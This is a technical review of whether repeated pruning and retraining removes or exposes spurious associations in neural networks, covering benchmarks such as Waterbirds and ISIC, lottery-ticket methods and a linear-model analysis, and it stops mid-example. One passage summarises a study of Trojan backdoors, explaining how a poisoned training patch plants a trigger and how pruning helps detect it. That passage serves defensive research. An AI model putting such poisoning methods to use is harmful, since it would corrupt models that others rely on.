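# Can Repeated Pruning and Retraining Reveal Which Learned Associations Are Spurious?

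## Spurious associations, pruning and the claim to be tested

A neural network learns whatever regularities in its training data help it predict the labels. Some of these are spurious associations, which are links between an input feature and the label that don't hold in the conditions where the model should work. A network that relies on one can score well in development but fail in use. Pruning means deleting some of a network's numerical weights, usually so that it needs less memory and computation. Research on the two subjects together suggests the conjecture that repeatedly pruning and retraining a network might remove its spurious associations, or at least show which of its associations were spurious.

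Waterbirds is a standard benchmark for the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and putting them on new backgrounds of open water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature, or invariant feature in some papers, meaning that its link to the label holds in all the conditions of interest. The background is the spurious feature. Images in which the spurious association fails, such as a waterbird in a bamboo forest, are called bias-conflicting examples. They are scarce, with only 56 of the 4,795 training images showing a waterbird on land.

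Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization. It looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for poor predictions. The average gives every image the same weight. A classifier that ignored the bird and read only the background would get about 95% of the training images right and every bias-conflicting image wrong. Because average accuracy hides this, researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They sort the test images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and take the accuracy of the group where the model does worst.

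Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a common image network, in the ordinary way on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark and gender is the spurious feature. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Blond men account for 1,387 of the 162,770 CelebA training portraits.

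Both networks had classified at least 99.9% of their training images correctly even in the worst group, so the problem was not visible in training error. Kumar's explanation, in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), is that a network classifies typical images with one shared rule and fits the exceptions one by one, in ways that a disturbance easily upsets. Kumar disturbed the inputs of a trained network, identified the images whose predictions flipped, and used them to rebalance training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. If this explanation is right, it is a problem for pruning, because deleting weights is also a disturbance and could destroy the memorized exceptions before it affects the shared rule.

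A gain in worst-group accuracy means little without the baseline from the same experiment. Ordinary training scores 60.0% on Waterbirds in Sagawa's experiments and 57.3% in Kumar's, but 74.9% in *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024). The make-up of the group also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix within the minority group changed.

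### Three senses of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, meaning that two quantities move together by coincidence or because an outside variable drives both. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from this meaning. But Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found a causal definition in only 12 (4%) of the 287 machine-learning papers they examined. The most common objection to a correlation, in 44% of the papers, was that it fails to generalize to new data. Papers also objected that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could do harm (28%) or that a human would not use it (18%), and many gave more than one reason.

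A spurious association is commonly defined as one that is not causal, one that is not stable across environments (data sources in which spurious associations differ in strength while core ones stay the same), or one that the developer did not intend. The third sense includes associations that are called spurious because they are irrelevant, harmful or unlike human judgement, since these descriptions all concern what people want from the model.

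An association can easily be spurious in one sense but not another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range and the brightness of the night sky vary together because both follow the phase of the moon. Changing one would not change the other, so the correlation is not causal, but it is stable, and a model could use it to predict tides fairly well.

The background in Waterbirds is a less clear case of a spurious feature than it seems. Moving a duck into a forest does not turn it into a landbird, so the background does not cause the label. Whether the association is stable depends on which images are used. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in their test set, so the association disappears there. On real lakes it would presumably hold most of the time, and a birdwatcher would be right to use it. *Spawrious* (2023),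 another benchmark, acknowledges that people use context too, and counts a spurious feature as harmful only when it can trigger a prediction by itself, without the object in the image. Bell and Wang add that researchers who appeal to generalization rarely specify which new conditions they mean, and no association holds under all possible conditions. The designers' choice of task, recognizing the bird, rules out the background in Waterbirds.

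The stakes are higher in a medical example, the archive of skin-lesion photographs kept by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign lesions in it have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, found that a network trained in the ordinary way took the patches as a sign of a benign lesion. The usual summary score, the area under the curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), did not reveal this. It was 0.93 on the full test set whether or not the training data had included images with patches.

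Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, directly measured a classifier's reliance on the patches. The patches, which are colour calibration charts, appeared in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. The team inserted patches into 361 malignant test images, excluding any image where the patch would cover the lesion. The classifier then labelled as benign 69.5% of the malignant images it had first classified correctly.

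The patches are spurious in all three senses. ISIC is also hard because its training data contain no malignant lesion beside a patch, so the rule "patch means benign" never fails there. To test on malignant lesions with patches, Le and colleagues had to add patches to malignant images by program. When Nauta and colleagues painted over every patch in the training images and retrained, inserting patches still switched the prediction to benign for 33.5% of malignant images. They suggest that this happened because the patches were now unfamiliar to the network. A network's reaction to a feature therefore doesn't prove that it has learned an association with that feature.

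An unintended proxy is a feature or goal that a model relies on in place of the one its developers meant, whether or not the two ever diverge in training. The ISIC patch is both a proxy and a spurious association, but a proxy need not be spurious in the statistical sense. Suppose a bird classifier relies only on the bill. The bill is part of the bird and its shape follows from the species, so it predicts the label on every background. But the developer wanted a model that recognizes the whole bird, and this one will fail when a leaf hides the bill. Le and colleagues observe in a footnote that shortcuts can also rest on non-spurious features that capture only part of the relation between input and label.

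Let $f$ be the function that the developer intended and $g$ the one that the model learned. If $g(x) = f(x)$ for every training input $x$, the two have the same training loss, so a method that uses only that loss cannot tell them apart. Bell and Wang note that infinitely many functions will fit a fixed training set perfectly. If $g$ also agrees with $f$ in every available environment, it passes the stability test too, and the only objection to it is that the developer intended $f$. Pruning could separate $f$ from $g$ only if the two functions use the weights differently.

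Even then, someone would have to decide which function was the right one. Rieger and colleagues say that what counts as the right reasons for a prediction depends on the practitioner. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) leaves the choice to a domain expert, who may keep a "spurious" concept because it works in practice. Experiments can still measure stability, since worst-group accuracy shows how well a model performs when an association breaks. Most of the evidence on pruning concerns associations that are spurious in the sense of being unstable.

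An association can also exist in the data without a model relying on it, and claims about pruning concern the model's reliance. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that one cannot tell from this figure alone whether a given model uses the word. They had a language model remove such cues from sentences while preserving the meaning, then checked whether a classifier's predictions changed. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested, and RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, relied on six.

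### Weights, masks and sparsity

A network turns an input into a prediction by multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the products, layer after layer. Training sets the values of these weights, which may number in the millions or billions. Pruning fixes some of them at zero. A mask $m$ is a list as long as the list of weights $\theta$, with a zero for each weight to remove and a one for each weight to keep. The pruned network is $f(x; m \odot \theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Sparsity is the share of weights at zero, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten remains.

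A re-sparsification loop is any procedure that alternates between removing weights and retraining, whether or not removed weights can return. The best-known version is iterative magnitude pruning, which *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes as cycles of training, masking the smallest weights and rewinding the rest to their values from early in training.

The terms "data pruning" and "activation sparsity" are easily confused with weight pruning. Data pruning deletes training examples and leaves the network intact. Activation sparsity means that most of a network's units output zero on any one input, but the network keeps all its weights and may use them on other inputs. Results about either one do not automatically apply to weight pruning.

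### The claim and its four premises

The claim about the loop has a weaker and a stronger form. The filter claim is that the loop makes a model rely less on spurious associations. The diagnostic claim is that an observer can use the changes between rounds to identify which associations were spurious.

The filter claim is appealing because a network with less capacity might have to drop its shortcuts. An undated project page, *Neural Network Pruning & Spurious Correlations*, raises this question and sets up an experiment on handwritten digits to test it. Other work offers some support for the claim. Barsbey (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reports that training in larger steps produces networks that are more robust to spurious associations and easier to compress. Le and colleagues trained a small network, with half its weights masked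 at random, on points in two interlocking crescents, and it relied less on the one coordinate that was almost enough to separate the classes. They conclude from their work on images that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only core features.

None of this establishes the filter claim. In Barsbey's experiments the learning rate produces both effects, so they do not show that compression causes robustness. Le and colleagues found their subnetwork with a training loss designed to break up clusters of images that share a spurious feature. Plain pruning, which uses only weight size or the ordinary training loss, might never find it. Results from Sagawa and colleagues also suggest that restricting a network can make it less accurate on rare images while it keeps the shortcut. Under ordinary training, a strong penalty on large weights, which is another way to restrict a network,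 cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy stayed at 95.7%.

Neither claim implies the other. Pruning might raise worst-group accuracy through so many small changes that nobody could trace them to a feature. Or a spurious association might survive pruning that destroys everything else, and its survival would give it away. In their straightforward form, though, both claims draw on the same premises:

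1. Spurious associations leave a distinct mark in the weights.
2. Pruning removes that mark first.
3. Retraining does not restore it.
4. An observer can read the change without already knowing the spurious feature.

The filter claim depends on the first three. The diagnostic claim also depends on the last, but it can hold with a different order of removal, as long as spurious and core associations disappear at different times.

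Evidence that shortcuts leave a distinct mark in a network is mixed. *Be Persistent* (2024) compared networks with and without shortcuts, more than a dozen of each, and found statistical differences in the pattern of connections between their neurons. However, telling two groups of networks apart is easier than finding the weights responsible for a shortcut in one network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found shortcut learning throughout the network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forgetting the core one. No single layer can therefore be pruned to remove the shortcut, though a mark could still exist as a pattern across layers.

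The most encouraging result is a theorem in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026). Under certain assumptions, one can recover a spurious factor from only the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. The guarantee does not hold for natural correlations, and a person must still inspect the recovered factor and judge whether it is worth removing.

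The order of removal looks more doubtful. According to *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), altering a simple or spurious feature often shifts a network's predictions more than altering a causal one. If large weights produce those effects, pruning the smallest weights will leave them in place. Retraining normally uses the same data, in which the spurious association still lowers the loss, so the training objective doesn't prevent the association from returning.

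No one appears to have published a test of whether the whole loop of pruning and retraining can detect spurious associations that arise naturally in data. Some researchers remove something other than parts of the network and then retrain. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), for instance, deletes bands of spatial frequency from the images, trains a new network at each level of deletion, and treats improved accuracy as part of the evidence for a shortcut.

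The nearest precedent with weights comes from computer security. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied Trojan attacks, in which an attacker plants an association on purpose. In the basic version, the attacker stamps a small patch on 1% of the training images and gives them a false label, so the network learns to assign that label to any image with the patch. The team ran iterative magnitude pruning on the poisoned data. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the patch still triggered the false label on 94.49% of test images after more than 99% of the weights had been removed, while accuracy on clean images had dropped to 11.38%, barely above guessing.

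Chen and colleagues could find this point without clean data or knowledge of the trigger. They trained a copy of each pruned network for ten more steps and measured how far the error rose along a straight line between the two sets of weights. The rise was largest for the network in which the planted association had survived pruning longer than the rest. From one such network they reconstructed a trigger that worked on 99.6% of images, compared with 48.0% for a trigger reconstructed from the unpruned network.

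The planted association was the last to disappear, which is the opposite of what the filter claim requires, and the detector relied on this. But a Trojan trigger is probably easier to detect than a lake behind a duck. The trigger is a fixed pattern paired with a false label, so the network has to learn to let it override everything else in the image. In Waterbirds, the background varies between pictures and matches the type of bird 95% of the time.

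## How a sparsify-and-retrain loop works

Chen and colleagues looked for planted associations with iterative magnitude pruning. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, set out its standard form:

1. Give the network random starting weights $\theta_0$.
2. Train it for $T$ steps, which yields the weights $\theta_T$.
3. In each layer, remove the fraction $p$ of the remaining weights that have the smallest absolute values, and record the removals in the mask $m$.
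4. Reset every surviving weight to its value in $\theta_0$.
5. Train the smaller network $f(x; m \odot \theta_0)$ and return to step 3.

Step 4 is rewinding. Each round removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining weights, so $(1-p)^n$ of the original weights are left after $n$ rounds. At 20% a round, that is $0.8^{10} \approx 10.7\%$ after ten rounds and $0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$ after twenty. LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, starts with 266,000 weights and would have about 28,600 left after ten rounds and 3,100 after twenty. The procedure takes a lot of compute because every round requires a full training run.

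Small weights go first because removing them should do little damage. Han, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *DSD*, derive this from a Taylor expansion of the training loss $L$. Changing a single weight $w_i$ by $\Delta w_i$ changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}\,(\Delta w_i)^2 .$$

At the end of training, the first derivative is close to zero. Removing the weight sets $\Delta w_i = -w_i$, so the loss rises by about half the second derivative times $w_i^2$. The second derivative takes a lot of computation, so Han and colleagues leave it out and rank the weights by $|w_i|$ alone. This ranking is a rough estimate of how much each weight helps the network fit its training data, and it does not depend on which feature a weight serves. In Waterbirds, a weight that helps to recognize a lake improves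 that fit too.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Earlier researchers had found that pruned networks trained poorly when restarted from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin suspected that the choice of starting weights caused this. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense (unpruned) network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone, from those same weights, to at least the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

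Formally, suppose that the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (its loss on held-out data) at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$. The masked network, trained on the same data, reaches its own lowest validation loss at step $j'$, with test accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis predicts that there is a mask $m$ for which

$$j' \le j, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \lVert m \rVert_0 \ll |\theta| ,$$

where $\lVert m \rVert_0$ is the number of surviving weights and $|\theta|$ the number in the full network. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork, together with its starting weights, a winning ticket.

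The accuracy in this definition is an average over test data from the same distribution as the training data, not worst-group accuracy. A shortcut that works on the training set also works on such a test set, so a winning ticket can match the original network's accuracy while still relying on the shortcut. Evidence for the hypothesis therefore doesn't show that pruning removes spurious associations.

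Results on Lenet supported the hypothesis. Pruning to 13.5% of the weights raised test accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy returned to its original level when 3.6% remained. Frankle and Carbin then kept the masks but drew new random starting weights. Accuracy now fell below the original network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets, so the masks evidently work better with their original starting weights.

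On larger networks, rewinding to $\theta_0$ often fails, so researchers rewind to a point shortly after the start of training instead. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, give about 1% of the way through training as a common choice. By then the weights contain some information about the data, possibly including an easily learned shortcut.

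### Three kinds of loop

"Re-sparsification" could mean pruning with rewinding, pruning with fine-tuning, or a loop in which removed weights come back. The differences matter for the filter claim because they determine what remains of a network's old associations when a new round begins.

Rewinding discards the trained values and keeps only the mask and the early weights, so what a round learned about an association can affect the next round only through the mask. Fine-tuning continues from the trained values of the surviving weights, so the network begins each round with most of its associations in place. *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) also describes a hybrid, learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained values but repeats the original schedule of large and then small training steps. According to earlier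 work summarized in the paper, the hybrid is at least as accurate as weight rewinding, and ordinary fine-tuning is less accurate than either.

In other loops the mask isn't permanent. Han and colleagues' dense-sparse-dense training trains a full network, removes typically 25% to 50% of the weights, and trains the rest. It then restores the missing weights at zero and trains everything together. The sparse phase is meant to improve the dense network. One pass cut the error of ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 24.0% to 22.9%. The cycle can be repeated, with diminishing returns. In the layer the team plotted, the restored weights stayed close to zero, while the distribution of the others hardly changed.

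Peste, Iofinova and colleagues (2021), in *AC/DC*, alternate between dense and sparse training many times within a single run. They train the dense network for ten epochs (passes through the data), then switch between sparse and dense phases every five epochs, and finish with a longer sparse phase. Each sparse phase begins with a new mask that keeps the largest weights across the whole network. The masks change less as training goes on, but they still change late in training.

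*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) presents RigL, a method that never trains the full network. It starts with a random sparse network. Every 100 steps, it drops some of the smallest weights and activates an equal number of missing connections. It picks the connections with the largest gradients because these should reduce the loss fastest, and starts their weights at zero. With 90% of ResNet50's weights missing, this rewiring raised ImageNet accuracy to 72.0%, from 65.8% with a fixed random mask.

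| Loop | Surviving weights restart from | Removed weights | Final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with rewinding | Values at or near the start of training | Stay out | Sparse |
| Pruning with fine-tuning | Trained values | Stay out | Sparse |
| Dense-sparse-dense | Trained values | All return at zero | Dense |
| AC/DC | Trained values | All return at zero in each dense phase | Sparse, with a dense version available |
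| RigL | Trained values | Some return at zero | Sparse |

An experiment by Peste and colleagues gives some idea of what a network forgets when it becomes sparse. They randomly corrupted the labels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tracked the network's predictions for those images. In sparse phases, the network tended to predict their true classes. As training went on, the dense phases allowed it to memorize the false labels.

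The sparse network avoided learning something false in its training data because it was less able to memorize exceptions. This is not good evidence for the filter claim, because in Waterbirds the exceptions are the bias-conflicting images, whose labels are correct. Peste and colleagues note that sparse phases also keep the network from memorizing hard examples, which can reduce accuracy.

### What repetition adds

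Repeated pruning is of little interest here unless it works better than one large cut. On Lenet, its advantage was modest. One-shot pruning, which removes all the unwanted weights at once, kept accuracy above the original level until about 5% of the weights remained, and iterative pruning did so until about 3.6% remained. Saleem and colleagues write that iterative pruning always does better in the literature. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, saying that it doesn't consistently do better and that the gap is small where it exists.

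*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, as summarized by Saleem and colleagues, explains why gradual removal helps. Retraining adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the removed ones and produces a new set of small weights, which the next round can remove with little increase in error. A single deep cut moves the network too far, into a region where error rises steeply. From their own experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Saleem and colleagues also report that the loop reaches solutions that generalize well but occupy a very small volume of the full weight space, so ordinary training doesn't find them.

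Su and colleagues tested whether the mask depends on the data at all. They gave the training images random labels and shuffled their pixels, pruned networks on these corrupted images, and then trained the pruned networks on the real ones. These masks should have been worse if pruning relied on information in the data, but they were just as good for networks rewound to their initial weights. In another test, they took masks from real data and randomly rearranged the surviving connections within each layer, and again accuracy didn't drop.

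Even random masks worked, as long as each layer kept a suitable share of its weights. With 90% of the weights removed from VGG19, another image network, random masks gave 93.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.66% for lottery tickets and 93.70% for the full network. Accuracy did not depend on whatever these tickets' masks recorded about the images, which is a problem for reading associations out of a mask. The main tests used one-shot pruning, although Su and colleagues also report that iteration hardly helps tickets of this kind. Tickets that kept part of their training, instead of going back to the initial weights, did pass the checks, because their performance depended on both the real data and the pattern of connections.

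Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, suggest that whether a mask matters depends on how stable training is. They pruned ResNet20 for 25 rounds, rewinding to the initial weights each time, and varied the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update. Small batches make training noisy. With the usual 128 images, each round ended at weights almost perpendicular to those of the round before, and the tickets did no better than the same masks with new starting weights. With batches of 1,024 or more, successive rounds ended close together and the loop found winning tickets.

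The closeness might have been a side effect, so Maene and colleagues tested whether it was necessary. They added a penalty to the loss that pushed the network away from all its earlier solutions:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{|\Theta|} \sum_{\theta_r \in \Theta} \cos^2\!\left(m \odot \theta,\; m \odot \theta_r\right).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of solutions from earlier rounds, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the cosine is zero when two sets of weights are perpendicular. With the penalty, the loop no longer found winning tickets. When the penalty applied only to the most recent solution, the network went back to the one before it.

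This result is a problem for the filter claim. If the loop succeeds because each round returns to much the same solution, the associations in that solution should return too, including the spurious ones. It is less clear how close the solutions are. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* found no rise in test error along a straight line between successive solutions, as long as both matched the full network's accuracy. Maene and colleagues found this only at medium sparsities, and Saleem and colleagues found a barrier when they measured training loss instead of test error.

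### What a mask contains

A mask from one network usually works badly in another, even if both have the same design and training data. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, trace much of the problem to how the neurons are numbered. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's function. A beak detector might therefore be neuron 12 in one network and neuron 40 in another, and a mask that keeps neuron 12's inputs would protect the wrong connections in the second network.

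Researchers trained two dense networks from different starting weights, matched their neurons by how similarly they responded to the training images, and rearranged the first network's pruning mask to fit the second. They then used the rearranged mask to retrain the second network from a point early in its training. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, with 90% of the weights removed, the second network reached 88.68% accuracy with the original mask and 89.38% with the rearranged one. The first network reached 91.15% when retrained with its own mask. Matching closed more of the gap in wider networks, where the algorithm aligns neurons more accurately.

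Someone who runs the loop several times from different starting weights can't compare the masks entry by entry without first matching the neurons, and that matching is only approximate. Repeating the final training from a single ticket is also a weak check. Five such runs disagreed with one another on only 3.5% of images, while networks from separate runs of the whole loop disagreed on 9.3%. A shortcut that appears every time someone retrains the same ticket may just be a property of that ticket.

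Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, were able to look directly at what a mask preserves. They trained very small networks to evaluate logical formulas, a task in which a neuron's features appear as recognizable patterns of positive and negative values. With the same number of active weights in the first layer, a network with a random mask reached an accuracy of 0.736 and one with a ticket's mask 0.767, close to the 0.771 of a dense network with twice as many weights there. The random mask led to only about 20% of the dense network's feature patterns at the same neurons, and the ticket's mask to about 53%. (The masks in this comparison came from an estimate of each weight's effect on the loss, not from weight size.)

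So a mask can contain information about features, at least in a toy network. But Bebchuk and Shavit also found that retraining often rebuilt a pattern at a different neuron. The ticket preserved a set of patterns that could fit together in the network, though their exact locations could change. If a feature disappears from one neuron, the network may therefore still have it at another.

Magnitude pruning eventually fails, and recent work suggests that it does so before the network is too small for the task. In *The feature-space alignment hypothesis for neural network sparsity*, Kong, Adler and Shavit (2026) found that accuracy collapsed when the pruned network's features diverged from those of the dense network. When they chose sparse weights to preserve those features, the networks performed well at sparsities where standard pruning with the same amount of retraining had degraded performance,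 on logic problems and on images.

The likely cause is that magnitude pruning ranks weights only by size, although a small weight can have a large effect if its input varies a lot. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) examines the consequences in language models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. Magnitude pruning disrupted these features more than two methods that take the activity into account, and the middle layers were the most sensitive under every method. A feature could therefore vanish in a late round because size was a poor measure of its weights' importance. The timing would then reflect the pruning rule more than whether the feature was core or spurious.

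### Local features in image networks

The best evidence that the loop selects for structure comes from fully connected networks, where every unit in the first layer receives every pixel and the design contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks, in contrast, are designed to process images in small patches. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) asked whether pruning a fully connected network could produce the same patch-based arrangement without it being designed in.

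They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on almost 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted into 1,000 categories. Each round removed 30% of the remaining weights. Accuracy had risen from less than 9% to more than 12% once 99% of the weights were gone. Those figures are low, but random guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time, and the team had deliberately kept the network simple.

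After pruning, the pixels still connected to a given unit tended to lie close together. Many of the best-connected units detected edges in one direction or patches of colour, much like the units of a trained convolutional network. Accuracy fell much faster when Pellegrini and Biroli removed the best-connected units than when they removed poorly connected ones.

The structure of the masks depended on both the data and the labels. As Pellegrini and Biroli cut the training set, down to 2% of its original size, the benefit of pruning disappeared and the masks came to look random. They also merged the 1,000 categories into ten groups, either by meaning (dogs, devices and so on) or arbitrarily. Pruning improved accuracy and produced local features only with the meaningful groups. With the arbitrary groups, the network mostly memorized its images, and the surviving connections had no visible structure.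 Su and colleagues, by contrast, found that masks made from scrambled data worked equally well. Pellegrini and Biroli used a different kind of network and rewound it to a point 1,000 steps into training instead of to the initial weights.

Redman and colleagues investigated how pruning based only on weight size can find local features. They compared ten rounds of iterative pruning with one-shot and random pruning to the same sparsity. Iterative pruning produced the most local structure, and one-shot pruning produced some. Random pruning produced none, so the structure did not come simply from having fewer weights.

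Their explanation rests on the statistics of images. Edges create correlations among three or more pixels that a Gaussian distribution, which has only means and pairwise correlations, cannot reproduce. When the team trained networks on artificial images with the same means and pairwise correlations as the photographs but no higher-order structure, iterative pruning found no local features. In networks trained on real photographs, they measured the kurtosis of $\lambda_i$, the weighted sum of pixels that enters unit $i$. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for one with a sharper peak and heavier tails. To judge a single weight $W_{ij}$, which connects pixel $j$ to unit $i$, they computed a score from the kurtosis with and without it:

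$$\text{score}(W_{ij}) = \frac{\operatorname{kurt}\!\big[\lambda_i^{(-j)}\big] - \operatorname{kurt}[\lambda_i]}{\operatorname{kurt}[\lambda_i]} \qquad \text{if } \operatorname{kurt}[\lambda_i] > 3,$$

with the sign of the numerator reversed if the kurtosis is below 3. A positive score means that removing the weight makes the unit's input less Gaussian.

The scores followed the order of removal closely. Weights that the loop removed in the eighth round had a clearly negative average score until seven rounds were complete, when the average turned positive. Other rounds showed the same pattern, and the score was not strongly related to a weight's size or sign. Each round seems to sharpen the features and so prepare for the next, which would explain why repetition helps. The experiments covered only shallow networks and small images, and Redman and colleagues could not prove that the loop's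 choices were the best available. Still, the order of removal clearly corresponded to a property of the features in this case, not just to the number of weights left.

### Noise is not a spurious association

The later version of Pellegrini and Biroli's study, *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge* (2022), describes pruning as a way to "sift out the noise". The noise here is random fluctuation in the weights caused by a limited sample. Pellegrini and Biroli think these fluctuations swamp the useful structure when data are scarce. With more data, the fluctuations shrink relative to the signal. The phrase is therefore not evidence for the filter claim, although a spurious association is also something unwanted that a network picks up from its data.

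Unlike noise, a spurious association doesn't shrink as the training set grows. If the background of each Waterbirds training image had been chosen by coin toss, it would match the bird in about 50% of the 4,795 images, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 4795}$, or 0.7 percentage points. Deviations of that size are noise, and quadrupling the number of images would halve them. The actual match is 95%, more than 60 standard errors from chance. Collecting more images in the same way would leave it at 95% and give the network stronger evidence for the association, so the background is signal when judged by the training data alone.

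A loop that removes noise may therefore preserve a shortcut, or even sharpen it. Pellegrini and Biroli saw structure emerge when data were plentiful and the network could predict the labels from visible regularities, and a good shortcut meets both conditions. The detectors that survived pruning, for edges and patches of colour, would be as useful for finding a calibration chart beside a skin lesion as for finding the lesion's border. Some of them responded to details that had no direct connection with the categories. The masks also reflected how the photographs were composed, with surviving connections concentrated at the centre and edges of the frame, where the training images had most of their visual structure.

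## Whether pruning removes spurious associations first

A loop that keeps signal and discards noise could still support the filter claim if spurious associations were usually weaker signals than core ones. This is easiest to check in a linear model, where each feature has a single weight, so one can calculate the order of removal.

### The order of removal in a linear model

*Lottery Tickets in Linear Models* (Elesedy, Kanade and Teh, 2020) analysed iterative magnitude pruning for models that sum weighted features, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j \phi_j(x)$. A feature $\phi_j$ can be any fixed function of the input, such as the output of a unit in an already trained network. Each round of their procedure trains the model until the squared error stops falling and removes one weight instead of a percentage of the weights.

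Suppose that all the features have the same average square and that no two of them overlap in the training data. The trained weight of feature $j$ is then proportional to

$$\phi_j(X)^\top y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_j(x_i)\, y_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is a training input and $y_i$ its label. The loop first removes the feature for which this sum is closest to zero, which is the feature that lines up least with the labels. Elesedy and colleagues call this rule the alignment heuristic. They show that the loop still follows it, approximately, when the features overlap slightly.

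The rule can fail when features overlap more. If every pair of features has the same correlation, training in effect subtracts the same amount from every feature's alignment, so a feature of medium strength can end up with the smallest weight.

The alignment heuristic ranks features by their strength in the training set, without accounting for their stability across environments. A background that matches the bird in 95% of the training images has a high alignment whether or not it will match in later images.

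Elesedy and colleagues also prove a guarantee about which features survive. They assume that the training labels follow $y = \Phi s + \xi$, where $\Phi$ holds the feature values, $s$ has only $k$ coefficients that are not zero, and $\xi$ is random noise of scale $\sigma$. With $p$ features, the guarantee needs

$$n \ge \frac{8\sigma^2}{\gamma^2 \lambda} \log\frac{2p}{\delta}$$

training examples, where $\lambda$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a loop that starts from zero weights and stops with at least $k$ of them left never removes a feature whose true coefficient is $\gamma$ or larger. (There is also a technical condition on redundancy among the features.) More data lowers the threshold $\gamma$. But if the formula behind the training labels gives the background a large coefficient, the theorem protects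 the background.

### A worked example

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let every feature also be $+1$ or $-1$. Feature $j$ agrees with the label with probability $p_j$, and the features are independent of one another once the label is known. The correlation of feature $j$ with the label is $r_j = 2p_j - 1$, and the correlation between two features is $r_i r_j$. With unlimited data, least squares gives

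$$w_j = \frac{r_j/(1-r_j^2)}{1+\sum_i r_i^2/(1-r_i^2)} .$$

The denominator is the same for every feature, and the numerator grows with $r_j$. As long as every feature agrees with the label more than half the time, the loop removes features in order of how often they agree with it, least often first.

In the first case, a core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and a spurious one agrees 95% of the time. Their correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.9, which give numerators of 2.22 and 4.74 and a denominator of 7.04. The core feature therefore gets a weight of 0.32 and the spurious one 0.67, so pruning removes the core feature. No prediction changes, because the spurious feature's larger weight already determined the sign of every sum. Accuracy stays at 95% in training and at zero on the bias-conflicting examples. Someone who looked only at the predictions would conclude that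 the core feature had been useless.

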